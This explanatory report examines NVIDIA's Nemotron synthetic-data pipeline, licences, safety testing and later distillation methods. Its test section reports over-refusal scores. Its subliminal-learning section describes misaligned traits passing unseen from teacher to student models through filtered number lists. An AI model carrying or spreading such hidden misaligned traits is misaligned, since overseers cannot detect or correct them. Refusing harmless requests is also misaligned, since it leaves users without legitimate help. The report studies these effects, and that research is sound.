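NVIDIA has since published a framework that covers some of the missing risks. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists four hazards that the most advanced models may present: cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Simkin, Pope and colleagues plan to stress-test such models against extreme scenarios and to restrict initial access to the weights of any model that shows frontier capabilities before release. They also describe garak as a "highest-priority assessment" before release.

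Simkin and colleagues' framework would probably not have treated Nemotron-4 as a frontier model. They define one as a general-purpose model that exceeds the most advanced existing models, and Nemotron-4 scored below GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks NVIDIA published for both. They write that NVIDIA had no frontier models in development. They also reject compute thresholds and instead score each product from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest score determines how much oversight the product gets.

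These criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. "Text generation" scores 2 for capabilities and a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" scores 5, but both descriptions fit a general chatbot. Level 2 only requires engineers to document their test results, while level 5 requires a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

The detailed assessment scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

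$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. The formula leaves out the number of people harmed. A very unlikely hazard with the highest score on everything else gets $1 \times 4 \times 4 = 16$, even if it could kill thousands. A frequent hazard with permanent effects, rapid onset and middling scores for detection and prediction gets $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$, even if the harm is minor. The formula may help engineers compare everyday problems, but it works poorly for rare catastrophes.

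### Tests of newer Nemotron models

Some tests from 2026 measure harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports tests of two Nemotron 3.5 models before and after extra safety training. Scale AI is an NVIDIA partner and sells this kind of training, so it has an interest in showing that it works. It also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2.

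One of the tests, FORTRESS, consists of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. It covers threats to national security and public safety, including weapons and attacks. The table shows the results for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning when it reasons before answering. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Training stage | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 25.8 | 8.0 |
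| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | No increase |
| After all extra training | 15.3 | 12.5 |

The first stage made the model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. The later stages reduced the risk further but made the model refuse more of these requests. Reasoning made a bigger difference than the extra training. Without reasoning, the risk score was 56.4 before the extra training and 38.1 after.

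Scale AI also wrote 260 requests to profile people, for example by guessing which job applicants are foreign-born, and paired each with a lawful version of the same task. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt at first declined only 8% of the profiling requests. Extra training raised that to 59%, and the model still completed 99.8% of the lawful tasks, but it went along with about two in five profiling requests. The initial 8% suggests that discrimination was still a weak point of NVIDIA's models two years after the "None" on the Nemotron-4 card.

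NVIDIA is now collecting tests of this kind in Model Risk Bench, a public suite it announced on 1 December 2026 with contributions from Microsoft and other partners. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) dates the suite's release to October, alongside guidance from NVIDIA and Microsoft on the risks of open models for businesses. The suite sorts those risks into categories and provides tests for each.

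IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, also lists contributions from Cisco for code security, privacy and content safety. The start-up Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on monitors that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent. Developers are meant to test a model, train it against the weaknesses they find, and test it again. Published test results from before and after each stage of Nemotron-4's training would have shown whether any stage made jailbreaks harder.

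## What outsiders concluded about synthetic data for open models

Developers need permission to train other models on a model's outputs, and in June 2024 few strong models came with it.

### Who may train on whose outputs

The NVIDIA Open Model License of 14 June 2024 places almost no restrictions on model outputs. NVIDIA (2024) claims no ownership of them and states that an output is not a "Derivative Model". No clause forbids using outputs to train other models, including competing ones. But users are responsible for the outputs and must cover NVIDIA's costs if a third party brings a claim over them.

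The 2024 licence also set no condition on safeguards. NVIDIA prohibited illegal uses and encouraged users to reduce harm, but a developer could train away the model's refusals without breaking the agreement. In the April 2025 version, NVIDIA (2025) added that users lose their rights if they bypass or weaken a safety guardrail in the model. In October 2025, NVIDIA made an exception for users who replace the guardrail with a similar one. It is unclear whether this clause binds people who downloaded Nemotron-4 in 2024, since their agreement mentions updates only for complying with laws and regulations. It is also unclear whether a learned tendency to refuse counts as a guardrail.

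OpenAI's terms were much stricter. Under its *Business terms* (2023), customers owned the outputs but could not use them to develop models that competed with OpenAI's products, such as a rival chatbot. They could still use the outputs to train classifiers for their own use, such as an internal spam filter, or to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* still contain the ban on competing models.

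Meta's licence for Llama 3, from April 2024, forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped the clause with Llama 3.1 on 23 July, 39 days after Nemotron's release, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows. Developers may now train on the outputs, but if they distribute the resulting model, its name must begin with "Llama". According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the naming requirement applies even when the new model contains no part of Llama.

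NVIDIA has since adopted a simpler licence for its newest models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 for Nemotron 3 Ultra and all Nemotron 3.5 models. Dolan submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative in *For Approval* (2026). Its text places no restrictions on outputs and does not mention guardrails. Nemotron 3 Nano and Super remain under an earlier NVIDIA licence. Developers still have to check each model's licence, because NVIDIA's separate Community Model License forbids using outputs to improve other companies' models without written approval.

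### Does the teacher limit the student?

NVIDIA also considered licence terms in its own pipeline, choosing Mixtral as the first data generator partly because its licence was permissive. NVIDIA began alignment while it was still training the base model. In the first round, it used Mixtral's data to align an early checkpoint, producing 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, which outperformed Mixtral. That model then generated the data for the second round, when NVIDIA aligned a later checkpoint to produce 340B-Interm-2-Chat.

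NVIDIA concludes that a student model can surpass the teacher that generated its training data. But the first 340B checkpoint already outperformed the base model of its teacher, Mixtral, so much of the student's advantage may have come from its own pretraining rather than from the teacher's data.

The improvement between rounds has the same problem, because the base model and the data changed together. If $S(b,d)$ is the score of base model $b$ after alignment on dataset $d$, the total gain is

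$$S(2,2)-S(1,1) = \bigl[S(2,1)-S(1,1)\bigr] + \bigl[S(2,2)-S(2,1)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the better base model, and the second is the effect of the better data. Separating them requires $S(2,1)$, the score of the later checkpoint trained on the older data. NVIDIA states that a better base model and better data each help on their own, but it gives no scores for either comparison in its account of the loop.

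Filtering can also make the training data better than the teacher's typical output. If a teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and a filter keeps 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the share of correct answers in the filtered data is $0.54/(0.54+0.08)$, or 87%. A student trained on this data could outperform the teacher, but some of the improvement would come from the filter.

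NVIDIA took the idea from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who ran a more controlled test at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong models on a weak model's labels and compared them with the same strong models trained on correct labels. With their best method, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was better than the weak model but well below what GPT-4 could do with correct labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, a task closer to NVIDIA's.

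NVIDIA was itself more cautious later. In *Llama-Nemotron*, Bercovich, Levy and colleagues (2025) wrote that learning from a teacher model's outputs limits a student model, especially one that is not fundamentally more capable than the teacher. To surpass their teacher, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

### Lambert's analysis

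Nathan Lambert, who led the work on the original RewardBench, was more readily convinced. In *Frontiers in synthetic data*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in June 2024, he wrote that it was time to stop doubting weak-to-strong generalization, although his heading called it "maybe real". He quoted NVIDIA's statement about the ceiling, but that statement has the problems described above.

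His other example isolates the effect of the data better. In *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a model trained only on chess games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500 when it consistently chose its most probable moves. Different players make different mistakes, so a model that learns what most of them would do can avoid many individual errors. This would not correct a mistake that most of the players consistently make, or one that a single teacher model consistently makes.

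Lambert still considered direct distillation, in which a strong model writes answers for another to learn from, the most effective use of synthetic data. It worked well for emails and summaries, but the best models of the time often failed at complicated code, so they provided fewer good answers to learn from. He also pointed out that many public datasets came from an old version of GPT-4, and that just regenerating the answers with a newer model could improve those datasets a lot.

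Lambert saw licences as a burden on large companies. NVIDIA had to use permissively licensed models or its own, while small developers trained on GPT-4's outputs and faced little objection. He said many of the bans on training on model outputs came from companies that supplied data to the model developers and wanted to protect their business.

Lambert considered filtering the most important factor in quality. He described NVIDIA's report as focused on building a very good reward model to use as a filter, and suspected that academic projects filtered too little. He asked readers whether they knew of any papers that discussed filtering at length, so his view rested largely on what companies reported doing.

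Two months later, in Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, Lambert counted Nemotron-4 among the reports that had established "a new default recipe" for training on preferences, along with those on Meta's Llama 3.1, Apple's models and, to some extent, Google's Gemma 2. The article's subtitle lists the shared ingredients as synthetic data, iterative training, human preference labels and a lot of filtering. Several companies converged on this recipe, which is good evidence that it works but doesn't show which ingredients are necessary.

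### Model collapse

The main worry about training on synthetic data is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation is trained on the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then used the model to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on it, and repeated the process.

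The models got clearly worse when trained without any of the original data. By the ninth generation, one passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Performance fell only slightly when the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

Rare content disappears first, because a finite sample often misses it. A simple case is a bell curve that each generation estimates from $n$ samples of the previous one. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance after $k$ generations is

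$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, only 37% of the original variance remains on average after 100 generations.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that model collapse depends on discarding the old data. In their analysis of linear regression, if each generation's data replaces the last, the error after $n$ generations is $n$ times the initial error. If the data accumulates instead, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the initial error. They also found that accumulating data prevented collapse in small language models and image generators. Lambert cited this result in his article.

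Filtering is a separate protection. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selecting the better synthetic examples can prevent the decline even if the selector makes mistakes, as long as it is good enough at telling better examples from worse ones.

Severe collapse was unlikely in NVIDIA's pipeline because it differs from the collapse experiment. NVIDIA reports using synthetic data mainly for alignment, after pretraining on trillions of tokens from the web, books and other sources. The second round of the loop started from a newer base checkpoint instead of the first round's instruct model. NVIDIA also used real prompts, human ratings and filters, and it describes only two rounds of the loop in detail.

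A milder loss of variety is harder to rule out. Nearly all the responses were synthetic, and NVIDIA does not say whether it kept older data as it generated more. A filter that keeps only high-scoring responses can also remove unusual ones, making the data less varied even as its average quality rises. Benchmark scores might not reveal this loss.

### Outside tests of the reward model

The filter's errors are another risk. If a reward model gives higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers, it will select for style, and every model trained on the data will pick up the same bias. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *RM-Bench* with correct and subtly wrong answers to the same prompts, each written in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists). The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy cases, the styles match in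 the normal cases, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the hard cases.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of NVIDIA's reward model and of the model with the highest average in the paper. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

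Style influenced NVIDIA's model less than Skywork's. The accuracy of NVIDIA's model fell by 25 points from the easy cases to the hard ones, while Skywork's fell by 42. The penalty for verbosity in NVIDIA's scoring formula may have helped. Still, NVIDIA's model was only slightly better than chance when a wrong answer looked better than the correct one.

It was also weak on technical content, at 59.8% for mathematics and 59.4% for code, compared with 87.5% for safety. NVIDIA partly avoided this weakness by using known answers for some mathematics problems.

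*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, including Lambert, 2025) gives another reason to treat the 92.0% on the original RewardBench with caution. It used new human-written prompts and mostly asked reward models to pick the best of four responses. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first version, partly because guessing succeeds only 25% of the time in this format. The paper also found that high scores predict how well a reward model chooses among finished responses better than they predict how well it works in reinforcement learning, where it helps if the reward model and the trained model share a base, as NVIDIA's did.

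### Subliminal learning

Even a perfect check of what synthetic text means can miss some problems. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%.

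Harmful traits spread in the same way. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and then had it write numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% before training.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical explanation, of which this is a simplified version. Suppose that both models start with the same parameters and that training moves the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. This changes the teacher's output on a given input by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. One small step of training the student to imitate the teacher moves its parameters by $\alpha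 J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is the positive step size. The movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

$$\Delta \cdot \alpha J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta = \alpha\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different parameters, its $J$ differs and the guarantee no longer holds.

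Cloud and colleagues did not test Nemotron-4, so applying their findings to it is an inference. In the first round of NVIDIA's loop, the teacher was Mixtral, which did not share a starting point with the student. In the second, teacher and student came from different checkpoints of the same training run. Hidden traits could plausibly transfer in that round, because the experiments found some transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point. NVIDIA's filters score the quality of responses and would not detect these traits. Developers who use Nemotron's outputs to train an unrelated model face less of this risk, although the student can still learn any bias visible in the text.

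### How developers used the model, and what came next

For *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA used Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct and a Mixtral model to rate the educational value of web pages. They trained small classifiers on the ratings and used them to help sort a vast collection of web text. The resulting pretraining dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. A much smaller model, Mistral NeMo 12B, wrote the synthetic part because running a 340B model at that scale would have taken a great deal of compute.

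NVIDIA soon turned to other companies' models for some of its data. Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3.1 405B to generate 14 million mathematics problems and solutions for NVIDIA's *OpenMathInstruct-2*. Meta's earlier licence would not have allowed developers to train other language models on this data. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly permits distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own models. NVIDIA used R1 as a teacher for Llama-Nemotron.

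Interconnects wrote in June 2026 that the post-training method had also changed, from supervised and preference fine-tuning in 2024 to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2025. Developers now write tasks with automatic checks for the model to practise on, as well as finished answers for it to imitate. NVIDIA's August 2026 overview of its published data lists about 2 million reinforcement learning tasks and 55 environments in which models can attempt them. It also lists about 50 million post-training examples, roughly 34 times the 1.46 million in Nemotron-4's four alignment sets, though the total covers several models.

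In 2026, several leading developers adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They train specialist models for areas such as mathematics or coding, then combine the specialists' skills in one student model. The student generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teachers assign to each token. NVIDIA has published recipes for this method, and in August 2026 it released five models with "Teacher" in their names.

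This approach replaces the single weak teacher of 2024 with several strong ones, but it may make subliminal learning more likely. If the specialists and the student start from the same base model, they meet the condition Cloud and colleagues identified for it. A flaw in one specialist could then reach the student even if nothing in the text reveals it.
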